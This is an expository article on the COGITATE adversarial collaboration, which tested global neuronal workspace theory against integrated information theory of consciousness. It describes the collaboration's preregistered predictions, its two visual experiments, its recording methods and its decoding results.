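# The COGITATE protocol: Lucia Melloni and colleagues' preregistered test of two theories of consciousness

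## The two theories and the terms of the joint test

COGITATE is a research collaboration in which supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed in advance on experiments that could count against either theory. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNW), information becomes conscious when a brain-wide network amplifies and broadcasts it. According to integrated information theory (IIT), an experience is identical to a certain kind of causal structure in a physical system. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene committed to GNW's predictions, and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch committed to IIT's.

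Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the terms of the agreement in *PLOS ONE* as a study protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace...*. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts lead the collaboration and share first authorship. The protocol sets out two experiments on human vision, the results that each theory's supporters expect, and rules for interpreting the outcomes. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results of the first experiment.

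### Consciousness and its neural correlates

Melloni and colleagues define consciousness as subjective experience, meaning what it is like, from a first-person perspective, to perceive, feel, act or think. Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, so experimenters usually infer it from the person's ability to report it. In the brain, they look for the neural correlates of consciousness (NCC), the minimal neuronal mechanisms jointly sufficient for a specific experience. The mechanisms are sufficient if the experience occurs when they are active, and minimal if they include nothing the experience can occur without. Signals from the retina normally lead to seeing a face, for instance, but a person can dream of a face with closed eyes, so the retina is not part of the NCC.

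A common way to look for the NCC is to show people a stimulus that they sometimes miss, ask whether they saw it, and compare brain activity on the seen and unseen trials. The difference includes the NCC, but also precursors and consequences of seeing. Someone who sees a face and has to press a button also registers that the face calls for a response, holds it in mind, makes a decision and prepares a finger movement. None of that happens when the face goes unseen. Most studies have relied on such reports or judgements, and Melloni and colleagues conclude that they have overestimated the NCC as a result.

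The prefrontal cortex (PFC), the front part of the frontal lobes, takes part in deciding, remembering and planning. Extra prefrontal activity on trials where people see the stimulus could therefore be the broadcast that GNW describes, or it could be what they do with the stimulus after seeing it. Dehaene (2025) points out in the supplement to *Adversarial testing* that visual neurons go on responding selectively during inattention and even under general anaesthesia, so activity at the back of the brain may come before consciousness or occur without it.

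Both theories make claims about the neural correlates of consciousness (NCC) themselves, so if those claims are right, the predicted activity should appear whatever the participant's task is. The first experiment therefore includes task-irrelevant stimuli, which participants see clearly but have no reason to respond to. This removes much of the activity tied to responding, but it does not separate conscious from unconscious visual processing. The protocol addresses that with a second experiment, which uses stimuli that people sometimes fail to see.

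### Global neuronal workspace theory

According to GNW, when a face appears on a screen, the brain first processes it locally and unconsciously. Many specialised circuits work in parallel, including those of the ventral visual stream, the chain of areas through which the brain identifies objects. During this stage, activity should be much the same whether the person is about to see the face or will fail to notice it.

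The decisive step comes at about 250 milliseconds, though Dehaene expects the delay to vary with the strength of the stimulus and with attention. If activity coding for the face reaches a threshold, it spreads into a network of neurons with long-range connections running in both directions, and that network amplifies and sustains it. This sudden activation is called ignition. It is non-linear, meaning that the response jumps once the threshold is crossed rather than growing steadily with the strength of the stimulus.

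Ignition makes the information available across the brain, so that many cognitive systems can use it. According to GNW, this broadcast is the conscious state itself, not something that follows it. A stimulus can fail to reach awareness either because it is too weak to set off ignition or because it arrives while other content occupies the workspace.

The proposed workspace neurons are mostly pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, with some in layer 5. They lie in prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate areas. Tracer studies in non-human primates have found reciprocal pathways linking the main regions, and diffusion imaging, which follows the course of nerve fibres, indicates that humans have them too. This work shows that a network with the proposed connections exists, but not that consciousness depends on it.

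The theory also predicts how long the activity should last. Ignition updates the brain's internal model when something unexpected arrives. If the face stays on the screen, there is nothing to update, and prefrontal activity can fall back to baseline. The brain may meanwhile hold the information through activity-silent maintenance, which probably relies on short-term changes in synapses rather than continuous firing. If the person notices the face disappear, a second brief ignition should follow. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the experience can still be continuous on this account, because it spans the interval from one update to the next. This position is slightly uncomfortable, since the protocol describes the silent store as non-conscious while the person apparently goes on seeing the face.

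### Integrated information theory

For IIT, Tononi and his colleagues reason in the other direction, starting from experience. They identify five properties that they take to be true of every conceivable experience, then work out what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. They call the properties axioms and the corresponding physical requirements postulates.

| Property | In experience (axiom) | In the physical system (postulate) |
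|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the subject, not for an outsider | The system takes and makes a difference within itself |
| Composition | It has structure | Subsets of units have causes and effects of their own, and these overlap |
| Information | It is the specific way it is | The system selects specific causes and effects |
| Integration | It is a single whole | The causal structure does not reduce to that of separate parts |
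| Exclusion | It has a definite border and grain | A definite set of units, at a definite grain, specifies the structure |

"Physical" here means only having cause-effect power, the ability to affect or be affected. In principle, an investigator could measure this power by putting a set of units, such as neurons, into every possible state and recording the probability of each state that follows. These conditional probabilities describe how the system's current state affects its next one.

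Integrated information, or phi (φ), measures how far this cause-effect power belongs to the system as a whole. Two groups of neurons that never influence each other don't form an integrated system, because an investigator could describe each group separately and lose nothing. Phi is above zero when dividing the system destroys causal structure. According to IIT, the NCC are the neuronal mechanisms that maximise phi across the brain, at whatever scale of space and time gives the maximum.

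The last step identifies the experience with the cause-effect structure. The components of the structure correspond one-to-one to the components of the experience, including the felt extension of space, the flow of time, and objects with their local qualities. The more irreducible the structure is, the more consciousness there is. Two of the protocol's predictions follow fairly directly. The structure's physical substrate has to persist for as long as the experience does, with no silent interval in the middle. The relations that bind the parts of the experience together should also appear as interaction between the brain areas that supply those parts.

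Nobody can carry out the full calculation for a human brain. Thirty units that are each on or off have more than a billion joint states, and the calculation covers all of them. With present methods, researchers therefore have to test IIT through something easier to observe.

### What the theories claim and where they place it

Ferrante and colleagues separate each theory into a core and a proposed biological implementation. The core of GNW is a computational idea, the global workspace, and the core of IIT is a mathematical one, integrated information. Neither core is easy to test directly, but experimenters can test the proposed implementations in the brain.

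IIT's proposed substrate of consciousness is the posterior "hot zone", made up of parietal, occipital and lateral temporal regions. The argument is partly anatomical, since neurons there are connected in a pattern, likened to a pyramid of grids, that should support high phi. The protocol says that the substrate lies primarily, though possibly not exclusively, in this zone. It calls the location an auxiliary prediction, so finding the substrate elsewhere would not refute IIT's claim that experience is identical to causal structure. GNW is more closely tied to its proposed anatomy because it describes prefrontal neurons as part of the workspace.

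The two proposals overlap because GNW also includes parietal and high-level sensory areas, so activity there cannot distinguish between the theories. The collaboration therefore focused on the PFC for GNW and the posterior cortex for IIT.

Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that when an experiment tests a theory's implementation, supporters can answer an unwelcome result by revising the anatomy and keeping the core. Dehaene also criticizes how IIT was tested. The first experiment used none of the theory's mathematics, including phi, and he thinks any physiologist would expect visual areas to produce the posterior activity it predicts. His objection is fair for the predictions about location and duration. It is weaker for IIT's prediction about connections between areas, which comes from the theory's account of how experience is bound together and which Ferrante and colleagues consider more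 distinctive of it.

### Why the rivals agreed to a joint test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design an experiment together and write down what each side expects before anyone collects or analyses the data. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice in the early 2000s. Older cases include a 1988 project in which Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, with Edwin Locke, worked through a dispute about goal setting. The protocol cites as a forerunner the 1919 eclipse observations that measured how much the Sun's gravity bends light.

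Consciousness research had good reason to try this approach, because its theories had developed in parallel and laboratories had mostly tested them one at a time. Ferrante and colleagues add that support for a given theory often depends heavily on a study's methods, which suggests confirmation bias. They cite a 2022 survey of the experimental literature by Yaron, Melloni, Pitts and Mudrik, so the leaders of the collaboration had documented the problem themselves. Rony Hirschhorn, a doctoral student on the project, said in a podcast interview (Middlebrooks, 2025, *Oscar Ferrante, Rony Hirschhorn and Alex Lepauvre discuss putting integrated information...*) that most researchers had run their experiments first and only afterwards interpreted the results as support for one theory or another. As a result, according to the COGITATE documentation, the field could not tell which theory explains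 more when both are given the same test.

A joint test assumes that the theories are competing to explain the same thing, but Mudrik (2025) raises the possibility that theories of consciousness differ in the phenomena they aim to explain. If so, it would be better to distinguish those phenomena first than to look for a single winner. This doubt is less damaging here because both sides committed to predictions about the same participants' brains as they looked at the same pictures.

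### How they reached agreement

The project began in March 2018, when a group of researchers met at the Allen Institute in Seattle to identify contrasting predictions and suggest experiments. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded COGITATE as the first in a series of what it calls Structured Adversarial Collaborations.

More than two theories were under discussion at the start. According to Hirschhorn's account in Middlebrooks, proponents who did not think the experiments could test their theory could drop out, and those who stayed signed a statement that the experiments could test it. Having signed makes it harder for a theory leader to argue later that the whole approach was unsuitable.

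Over the following months Melloni, Mudrik and Pitts worked with the theory leaders to settle the experiments, recording methods, sample sizes, exclusion criteria and analysis methods. They set these out in a preregistration, a dated record of a study's plans that others can check against what the researchers did. The first version, *Preregistration file - v1 - January 2019*, lists Dehaene, Koch and Tononi among its authors. The team then ran pilot studies of behaviour and eye movements with more than 250 participants across the two experiments. They amended the preregistration after the pilots, amended it again after trials in the six laboratories that would collect the data, and froze it before data collection began.

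Melloni and colleagues submitted the protocol to *PLOS ONE* in November 2021, when data collection was about half complete. The evidence that the predictions came before the data is therefore the preregistration, not the journal article. The frozen version of the preregistration fixed the design, the predictions and the expected outcomes, while the team locked the detailed analyses later, in stages.

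Agreeing in principle was easier than settling the details. Alex Lepauvre, another member of the team, told Middlebrooks that the researchers repeatedly found a prediction too vague to analyse and had to go back to the theorists with a proposal. For example, papers on both theories used the terms "frontal" and "posterior" activity, but authors differed widely over which areas those words covered. Hirschhorn said that this project was the first in which the theories' supporters named the specific regions relevant to maintaining a visual experience. This was useful whatever the experiments found, because a prediction about an unspecified "front of the brain" is hard to disprove.

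Melloni, then at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt, worked on nearly every stage of the project. According to the list of contributions on COGITATE's web page about its 2025 *Nature* paper, she, Mudrik and Pitts designed the collaboration, raised its funds, managed the consortium and wrote the paper's first draft. She also helped develop the experiments and predictions, supervised the pilot studies, co-led the New York site and the team that analysed recordings from electrodes inside the skull, and helped plan the public release of the data.

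The collaboration gave data collection and analysis to researchers it described as neutral between the theories. The separation was not complete, because the collaboration listed Melanie Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as the principal investigator for recordings at Wisconsin, one of three sites that worked with epilepsy patients.

### The five points of difference

The protocol lists five points on which the theories' predictions differ. In the table, "category-selective areas" are visual regions that respond most to one kind of stimulus, such as the fusiform face area for faces. "Decoding" means training a classifier to tell from brain activity what a person is seeing, and "synchrony" means a consistent timing relation between the rhythmic activity of two areas.

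| Point of difference | GNW | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the NCC | PFC, together with parietal and high-level sensory areas | Mainly the posterior hot zone |
| Decodable content | Present in the PFC as well as in sensory areas | Greatest in posterior areas |
| Timing | Brief ignition at onset and offset | Activity lasts as long as the experience |
| Pre-stimulus activity | High prefrontal and parietal activity makes seeing less likely | High excitability or synchrony in visual areas makes seeing more likely |
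| Connectivity | Synchrony between the PFC and category-selective areas | Synchrony between category-selective and early visual areas |

Few of these rows contain predictions that strictly exclude each other. A face might be decodable from the PFC but more decodable from visual cortex, which would suit both theories. Likewise, prefrontal activity could be brief while posterior activity was sustained. Oscar Ferrante told Middlebrooks that, as the team turned theoretical questions into testable hypotheses, it realized that both theories could be right on some questions, and that on others the outcome for one had no bearing on the other. The protocol is therefore closer to a separate test of each theory than to a contest between them, and both could pass or both could fail.

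The row on pre-stimulus activity also differs somewhat from the others, because it concerns why people see a stimulus on one occasion and miss it on another. Only the second experiment, which includes unseen stimuli, can address that question.

### How the outcomes were to count

For each prediction, the protocol lists possible outcomes and marks positive ones green and negative ones red. Yellow marks a negative outcome that is less conclusive because limits of the recording method or the analysis might explain it. For example, sensors outside the head may fail to pick up a response that exists. The combination of outcomes determines whether a theory passes, fails or is challenged.

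Scoring failures in this way requires evidence that an effect is absent. Ordinary significance tests cannot provide this, because a non-significant result may only mean that the data were too weak to detect an effect. The protocol therefore adds Bayesian statistics. The Bayes factor BF01 is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. A value of 5 therefore favors the absence of an effect, while a value near 1 favors neither possibility.

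Ferrante and colleagues weighted the predictions by how central each was to its theory and how well the available methods could test it. For decoding, GNW's prediction that the content of experience would be found in the PFC regardless of task was among the most critical, since the theory is about the broadcasting of content. IIT's prediction that posterior areas would give the best decoding was non-critical, because the theory concerns what a system specifies for itself, and a classifier measures what an outside observer can extract. The timing test was stricter for IIT, which needed both sustained activity and sustained content. GNW's main test was the level of activity alone, because a brief return of content at the end of a stimulus would be hard to detect.

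These weights are reasonable readings of the theories, but they are stated in words rather than numbers. The collaboration had no formula for combining a critical failure in one recording method with a non-critical success in another, and Ferrante and colleagues write that the field urgently needs one. Melloni and colleagues had warned in the protocol that the experiments might not give an unambiguous answer.

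The theory leaders also agreed beforehand on how to interpret each outcome. COGITATE names Dehaene and Tononi as the adversaries who accepted these interpretations. This was meant to stop either side from deciding what a result meant only after seeing it. The agreement did not oblige anyone to change their mind, and the 2025 paper includes separate discussions of the findings by the consortium and the supporters of each theory.

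## The two experiments and three ways of recording the brain

In Experiment 1, people look at pictures they can hardly miss, so that researchers can study what the brain does while an experience lasts. In Experiment 2, a demanding video game makes people miss some pictures and notice others of equal physical strength. The protocol calls for recording the brain in both experiments with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), magnetoencephalography (MEG) and intracranial electroencephalography (iEEG).

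### Experiment 1: one face in two kinds of block

Participants saw one picture at a time in the centre of a screen. Each picture showed a face, an object, a letter or a false font (a meaningless symbol), and each category had 20 examples. The picture stayed on for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, and a blank screen filled the rest of the two-second trial. Half the pictures showed a front view, and the other half showed a view turned 30 degrees to the left or right.

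Participants looked for two targets in each block. In some blocks, they were shown a particular face and a particular object at the start, and pressed a button whenever either appeared, from any angle. In other blocks, the targets were a letter and a false font. Targets were rare. In the MEG version, they appeared two to six times per block, among 32 other pictures, eight from each category.

When a block has a face as a target, a participant who sees a different face has to compare it with the remembered target and decide not to press. When the targets are a letter and a false font, the same face appears in the same place, and the participant still sees it but has no reason to examine it. Brain activity that distinguishes the face from an object in both blocks could therefore reflect the experience of seeing it, while activity that does so only in the first block probably reflects the search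 for the target.

The analysts trained a classifier to tell faces from objects in one kind of block and tested it in the other. They never had it compare faces with letters, because only one of those categories was relevant to the task in any given block, and the classifier could have succeeded by detecting that relevance instead of the category itself.

Orientation gives a stricter test than category. A target counted from any angle, so participants never needed to know which way a face was turned, even when searching for faces. But a person looking for a letter might still register that a face isn't one. Ferrante and colleagues accept that they cannot entirely rule out this kind of task engagement.

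The comparison only works if people consciously see the irrelevant pictures. Melloni and colleagues checked this in a control experiment with a surprise memory test, in which accuracy and confidence were similar for relevant and irrelevant pictures. Ferrante and colleagues report in the *Supplementary Information* to the 2025 paper that participants in the main experiment detected about 97% of targets. They wrongly pressed the button for 1.7% of relevant pictures and 0.7% of irrelevant ones, which suggests that they treated the two differently.

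The design also assumes that people experience a picture for as long as it stays on the screen. That is reasonable for a single picture at the point where someone is looking, and eye tracking confirmed that participants kept looking there. But eye tracking cannot show whether their attention stayed on an irrelevant letter for a full second and a half.

### What each recording method adds and misses

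fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in neural activity. It covers the whole brain in small cubes, here two millimetres wide, and so it is good at showing which areas carry information about a face. It is poor at showing when. The scanners took one image every 1.5 seconds, and the blood response itself is slow, so fMRI could not separate a brief burst at the start of a picture from activity lasting as long as the picture did.

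MEG measures the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head, here with 306 sensors sampling a thousand times a second. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (Liu, Ferrante and colleagues, 2026) describes MEG's spatial resolution as modest. Researchers have to calculate where in the brain a signal came from, and strong activity in one area can seem to come from another. This leakage is a particular problem for a test of GNW, because a strong signal from visual cortex could be mistaken for a weak one in the PFC.

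iEEG avoids much of that problem by recording from electrodes on or inside the brain. The participants are people with epilepsy whose doctors have implanted the electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Seedat, Lepauvre and colleagues (2025), in *Open multi-center intracranial electroencephalography dataset with task probing conscious visual perception*, point out that the doctors choose the positions on clinical grounds alone, so coverage varies greatly from one patient to the next. The patients also do the task in a hospital room, often on medication. In Experiment 1 the uneven coverage mattered more for IIT. Only 12 electrodes lay in V1 and V2, the early visual areas that IIT's synchrony prediction requires, against 472 in the PFC.

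At least two laboratories used each method. Yale University and the Donders Institute in Nijmegen collected the fMRI data, the University of Birmingham and Peking University collected the MEG data, and hospitals linked to New York University, Harvard and the University of Wisconsin collected the iEEG data. A fault in one scanner or a habit of one team could produce an effect that a second laboratory would not find. Khalaf, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*, also give reducing bias as a reason for using several laboratories. The laboratories followed shared written procedures and used the same models of equipment where they could.

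### Samples and the locking of the analyses

Melloni and colleagues set the sample sizes at two and a half times the usual size for each method. That meant 50 people per laboratory for fMRI and MEG, where 20 was common, and 25 for iEEG, where 10 was common. They expected a better than 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, even if a fifth of the data proved unusable.

| | fMRI | MEG | iEEG |
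|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Recruited | 120 | 102 | 34 |
| Kept after quality checks | 108 | 97 | 32 |
| Used to tune the analyses | 35 | 32 | No separate group |
| Used for the main tests | 73 | 65 | Up to 32 |

The fMRI and MEG samples were larger than planned, but the iEEG sample was well short of its target. Three of the included iEEG patients had missed the preregistered standard for task performance. Ferrante and colleagues kept them because iEEG data are hard to obtain, and disclosed the decision as a deviation. Seedat and colleagues later released data from 38 patients, fewer than the planned 50.

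The division of the data changed as well. The protocol called for developing the analyses on half the participants, then running them unchanged on the other half. The team instead used one third for development and two thirds for testing. Both splits were meant to guard against the same problem: if analysts choose a classifier or decide how much to smooth a signal while looking at the data that will decide the question, they can drift towards the answer they hope for. The team made these choices on the first third and added the details to the preregistration before turning to the rest. The new proportions seem an improvement because they left more participants for testing. Results from the two stages largely agreed.

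There was no such split for iEEG. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the recordings are rare, electrode positions depend on chance, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made collection even harder. These are good practical reasons, but without a split, the iEEG results are less protected against analysis choices that happen to suit one sample. For the decoding analyses, the team also pooled electrodes from 29 patients as if they all belonged to one person. Pooling covers much more of the brain but does not show how consistent a pattern is from patient to patient. The tests of timing nevertheless relied heavily on iEEG, since fMRI was too slow for them.

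### How a Bayes factor can support the absence of an effect

Several predictions fail only if something is missing, such as information about a face's orientation in the PFC. Written as a formula, the Bayes factor that the protocol relies on in such cases is:

BF01 = P(data | no effect) / P(data | effect)

Suppose a classifier labels each of 100 trials "face" or "object". If the brain area holds no information, the classifier is guessing, and the chance of exactly 50 correct answers is about 0.08. The alternative hypothesis, that the area does hold information, requires an assumption about how accurate the classifier would be. A simple one is that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, which gives each possible score, from 0 to 100 correct, a probability of 1/101. Fifty correct answers then give a BF01 of about 8, in favour of no information. Sixty correct give about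 1.1, which barely favours either hypothesis. Seventy correct are more than 400 times as probable if the area holds information than if it does not.

Ferrante and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation for iEEG decoding and estimated the baseline by shuffling the trial labels. They generally took values above 3 as support for the absence of an effect.

In the simple version, a score of 55 out of 100 gives a BF01 of nearly 5 in favour of no effect, even though an area with a little information might produce that score. The alternative hypothesis includes accuracies as high as 100%, so it gives little weight to small effects. With 550 correct out of 1,000, the same calculation favours an effect by about six to one. A Bayes factor can therefore be evidence against an effect of the size the alternative describes even when a weaker effect exists.

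The choice of model can also make a practical difference. The consortium and Khalaf and colleagues both tested whether people at Yale and Nijmegen were equally good at spotting targets. The consortium reported a BF01 of 20 in the *Supplementary Information*, while Khalaf and colleagues obtained 5.07 with a different test and more participants. Both results favour no difference between the sites, but the consortium's is considerably stronger evidence.

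### How neutral the data collection was

Ferrante and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that theory-neutral teams conducted all the research, and that the theories' proponents were kept separate from data collection and analysis.

The contributions that Ferrante and colleagues list on COGITATE's website do not fully support the claim of separation. Melanie Boly was both a proponent of IIT and the head of the Wisconsin iEEG site. She was also one of four experts who advised on methods, and she helped write the IIT supporters' response to the results. Ferrante and colleagues do not explain in the list how these roles fit with the claim.

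The overlap probably had little effect on the findings. Two other researchers, Urszula Gorska-Klimowska and Csaba Kozma, collected the Wisconsin recordings. Simon Henin in New York and Alex Lepauvre in Frankfurt carried out the main iEEG analyses, under supervisors from New York and Harvard. The task was the same at every site, and doctors had decided where the electrodes went. Still, the claim of complete separation is inaccurate, and the exception is in iEEG, the method without a separate group for testing.

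The protocol was inconsistent about neutral analysis. Melloni and colleagues committed to it, but they also described a data analysis team that would include "the two theory leaders". The published contributions do not credit Dehaene or Tononi with any analysis, so the project seems to have turned out more neutral than that passage suggested.

### Experiment 2: a game that makes people miss faces

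To make people miss pictures, Melloni and colleagues relied on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Researchers often make people miss a picture by showing it faintly or very briefly, but then the seen and unseen pictures may differ physically.

The player moves a coloured orb along the bottom of the screen, catching falling disks of the same colour and avoiding the others. The game adjusts its difficulty to keep the player busy. Four squares rotate behind the game. Every few seconds, either a large, high-contrast face or object appears on one of the squares, or the background changes without showing a face or object. The picture lasts half a second, fading out over the last quarter-second, while scrambled patterns appear on the other squares.

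From time to time the game pauses, an arrow points to one of the squares, and the player says whether a picture had just appeared there. Sometimes none had, which shows how often the player says yes by mistake. Because people vary a lot in how much they notice, the team planned to screen fMRI and MEG volunteers beforehand and keep those who reported between 5 and 32 of 40 pictures. This provides enough trials with noticed pictures and enough with missed ones, but the results then exclude people who are very observant or very easily absorbed in the game.

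Participants then watch a replay of the same display, but this time they ignore the game and look for faces in some runs and objects in others. They press a button only for the category they are looking for. The pictures are now easy to see. A face can be seen or missed during the game, and seen with or without a button press during the replay. If a pattern of brain activity reflects seeing a face, it should occur in all these cases except when the face is missed.

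The decoding and synchrony predictions carry over from Experiment 1 with that addition. According to GNW, the PFC should hold information about the category and position of a seen picture, but not a missed one, between about 300 and 500 milliseconds. Supporters of IIT expect posterior activity patterns to be similar for seen faces whatever the task.

One of the two predictions specific to Experiment 2 concerns brain activity before the picture appears. GNW's supporters expect more PFC activity before a picture that is missed, while IIT's supporters expect greater excitability or synchrony in visual areas before a picture that is seen. Melloni and colleagues planned to test both expectations with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of seeing a picture change with the activity before it.

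GNW's version of the prediction would support the theory only fairly weakly, even if it came true. A player in a difficult stretch of the game is likely to have a busier PFC and to miss more of the background, and we would expect that without assuming a global workspace.

The other prediction comes from GNW. Because ignition should begin at about 250 milliseconds, the prefrontal response should be stronger to seen faces than to missed ones only after that point. The planned analysis compares the first 250 milliseconds with the next 250. IIT makes no explicit prediction about this timing, so the result tests only GNW.

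### What Experiment 2 has found so far

The consortium has run the second experiment and released new preregistrations for its fMRI and MEG parts, but the results have appeared only in conference reports. ARC-COGITATE's *Publications* list, which runs to May 2026, includes no results paper from Experiment 2.

*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* (Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, 2026) reports findings from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. The team recorded EEG together with MEG. Pitts and colleagues presented the work at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's meeting in March 2026 and at the Vision Sciences Society's in May.

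They began with the third of the trials on which the game paused and players reported what they had seen. The question came 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Seen and missed pictures differed in three stages:

| Approximate time after the picture appeared | Difference between seen and missed pictures |
|---|---|
| 220–270 ms | A negative wave, the visual awareness negativity |
| 320–550 ms | A negative wave over the front and centre of the head, with a positive wave over the back |
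| 800–1,000 ms | A late positive wave, the P3b |

On the other two thirds of trials, nobody asked the players anything. Pitts and colleagues trained a classifier on the trials with reports to separate seen from missed pictures, then used it to label the trials without reports. The two earlier stages appeared again, but the P3b did not. Pitts and colleagues conclude that the P3b is tied to reporting, and that awareness may need a second stage of processing after the first negativity.

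The earlier waves reappeared partly because of how the classifier works. It had learned to recognise seen trials in part by those waves, so it would pick out trials that contained them. The missing P3b is more informative, because earlier work on GNW had treated the P3b as a sign of conscious access, and here it appeared only when there was a question, 300 to 500 milliseconds afterwards.

These findings bear most directly on GNW's preregistered prediction of a seen–unseen difference after 250 milliseconds. The second stage falls mostly within this late period, which fits the predicted timing. The first begins about 30 milliseconds too early, but this small departure may not matter because the prediction was specifically about the PFC. The location of the effect is less certain than its timing, because a wave over the front of the scalp need not come from the front of the brain, and one source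 can produce a negative wave at one end of the head and a positive wave at the other. The effect would count as ignition in the PFC only if an analysis that traces signals to their sources found it there.

The rest of the EEG findings fall outside the preregistered tests. The protocol contains no predictions about the P3b or two stages of awareness. Pitts and colleagues also do not report on the parts of Experiment 2 for which both theories had predictions: activity before the picture appeared, whether the PFC held information about what players saw, and synchrony between areas.

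## Where conscious content is found and how it is maintained

The first two predictions of Experiment 1 concern which brain areas carry information about a clearly seen picture, and for how long. GNW describes consciousness as broadcasting, so its supporters expected both the PFC and visual cortex to hold this information. Melloni and colleagues give a time window for this, 300 to 500 milliseconds after the picture appears. IIT's supporters expected classifiers to work best on posterior activity and named no time window.

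### The pass rule and the difficulty of orientation

For a theory to pass, classifiers using data from the brain areas it predicted had to distinguish the categories in at least one pair (faces and objects, or letters and false fonts) and identify orientation for at least one category. Category decoding also had to carry over from one kind of block to the other, so that it could not come only from the search for a target.

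Orientation was irrelevant in every block, which makes it the stricter test and let the analysts pool the blocks. It is also harder to detect, because two views of the same face differ much less in the activity they produce than a face and an object do. Faces and objects activate partly different patches of visual cortex, which even a coarse recording can separate. A failure on orientation is therefore more serious for a theory than a failure on category, but limits of the equipment could also more easily explain it.

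### What the classifiers could tell

Ferrante and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Feature and method | Posterior areas | PFC | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object, iEEG | Above 95% | About 70% | 50% |
| Face or object, fMRI | About 75% | About 60% | 50% |
| Face orientation, iEEG | About 95% | Not above chance | 33% |
| Face orientation, MEG | About 75% | 35% | 33% |
| Face orientation, fMRI | About 45% | Not above chance | 33% |

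The orientation figures for iEEG and MEG are not directly comparable with the others because they come from averaging several trials, which reduces noise.

Both theories passed the test on category. In iEEG, posterior areas distinguished faces from objects for roughly as long as the picture lasted, while the PFC did so only between about 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. The two regions had almost the same number of electrodes, 583 and 576, so the difference in accuracy does not come from having fewer electrodes in the PFC. In fMRI, the prefrontal result was confined to parts of the middle and inferior frontal cortex, and letters and false fonts could be told apart across tasks only in posterior areas. The consortium concludes in the *Supplementary Information* that the prefrontal activity looks more like a "localized spark" than widespread ignition. However, GNW does not require the whole PFC to become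 active, since it describes ignition as the activation of a subset of workspace neurons.

IIT easily passed the test on orientation, but GNW did not. The iEEG data favoured the absence of face-orientation information in the PFC, with Bayes factors between 5 and 9. In fMRI, 34% to 55% of prefrontal voxels (the small cubes that the scanner measures) supported absence, 1% to 9% supported presence, and the rest were inconclusive.

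The remaining result, 35% accuracy in MEG, is only two points above guessing, but the *Supplementary Information* gives a Bayes factor of almost 12,000 in favour of an effect, so it is unlikely to be chance. However, the signal may not have come from the PFC. Decoding the same information from posterior areas reached 75% accuracy, and Ferrante and colleagues could not rule out that a little leakage from those areas produced the 35% in the PFC.

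Whether GNW passed therefore depends on how one reads the rule. If a theory needs evidence for both features, GNW's case rests entirely on that MEG result. But Ferrante and colleagues also describe their approach as lenient and say that evidence for any one feature is enough to avoid failure. On that reading, the category result is sufficient. They do not declare an outright failure, but they list the weak representation of orientation and identity as a key challenge to the theory.

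Participants presumably saw which way an object was turned, yet neither iEEG nor fMRI classifiers could decode this, even from posterior areas. This is a reason for caution about all the negative results, because decoding can fail either when the information is absent or when it is in a form the recording does not pick up.

### Why adding the PFC made no difference

IIT's supporters also predicted that adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones would not improve a classifier's decoding of conscious content. Adding them did not improve decoding in iEEG or MEG, and made it worse in some iEEG comparisons. The Bayes factors against an improvement in telling faces from objects were about 19,000 for iEEG and 3 for MEG.

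GNW's supporters can accept this result too. On their account, the PFC receives and broadcasts information that visual areas have already computed, so its copy adds no new information. The lack of improvement therefore does not count against GNW, although an improvement would have counted against IIT. The iEEG test was also not very demanding, since a classifier that is right more than 95% of the time has little room to improve.

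fMRI gave a slightly different answer. Adding the PFC raised accuracy by 1% or 2%, depending on which prefrontal areas the analysts included. They did not count this against IIT, on the grounds that fMRI has poor time resolution. The reason is a little odd, because IIT had specified no time window for decoding.

### Whether the recordings were too coarse

In the *Supplementary Information*, Dehaene gives more weight to the positive results than the negative ones. The PFC carried information about faces and objects even when they were irrelevant to the task, which counters earlier claims that prefrontal activity only reflects reporting. On orientation, he argues that prefrontal neurons with different preferences are mixed together, whereas visual neurons with similar preferences form clusters. An intracranial electrode pools the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, so it can detect a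 preference shared by a cluster but may average away the differences in a mixed population.

In his 2026 Collège de France lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene supports this with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Several of the studies use binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and the animal sees them alternately. In a 2022 experiment by Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues, the images moved up or down, and the monkey's eye movements showed which one it was seeing, so it did not have to report it. Prefrontal neurons that preferred upward or downward motion switched on and off with the perceived direction. In another experiment, Bellet and colleagues could identify any of 10 to 15 pictures from the activity of groups of prefrontal neurons, even when the pictures followed one another every tenth of a second.

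The consortium answers that its methods detected category in the PFC, so it takes their failure to detect identity and orientation there seriously. It suggests that the PFC may broadcast only part of conscious content, such as categories and abstract concepts. The monkey data count against this suggestion, since direction of motion is hardly an abstract category. They are weaker evidence that the PFC is necessary. According to Dehaene's lecture, 60% to 90% of lateral prefrontal neurons follow what the animal sees, but so do about 90% of neurons in the high-level visual areas of the temporal lobe, which belong to IIT's posterior hot zone.

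Dehaene also cites a 2009 study in which 15 patients with damage to the left PFC needed better viewing conditions than healthy people to see a briefly flashed digit. This is evidence that the PFC affects what reaches awareness, but the patients could still see. IIT's supporters predict that selectively inactivating the PFC would not stop people from seeing faces, though it might remove some abstract or evaluative aspect of the experience.

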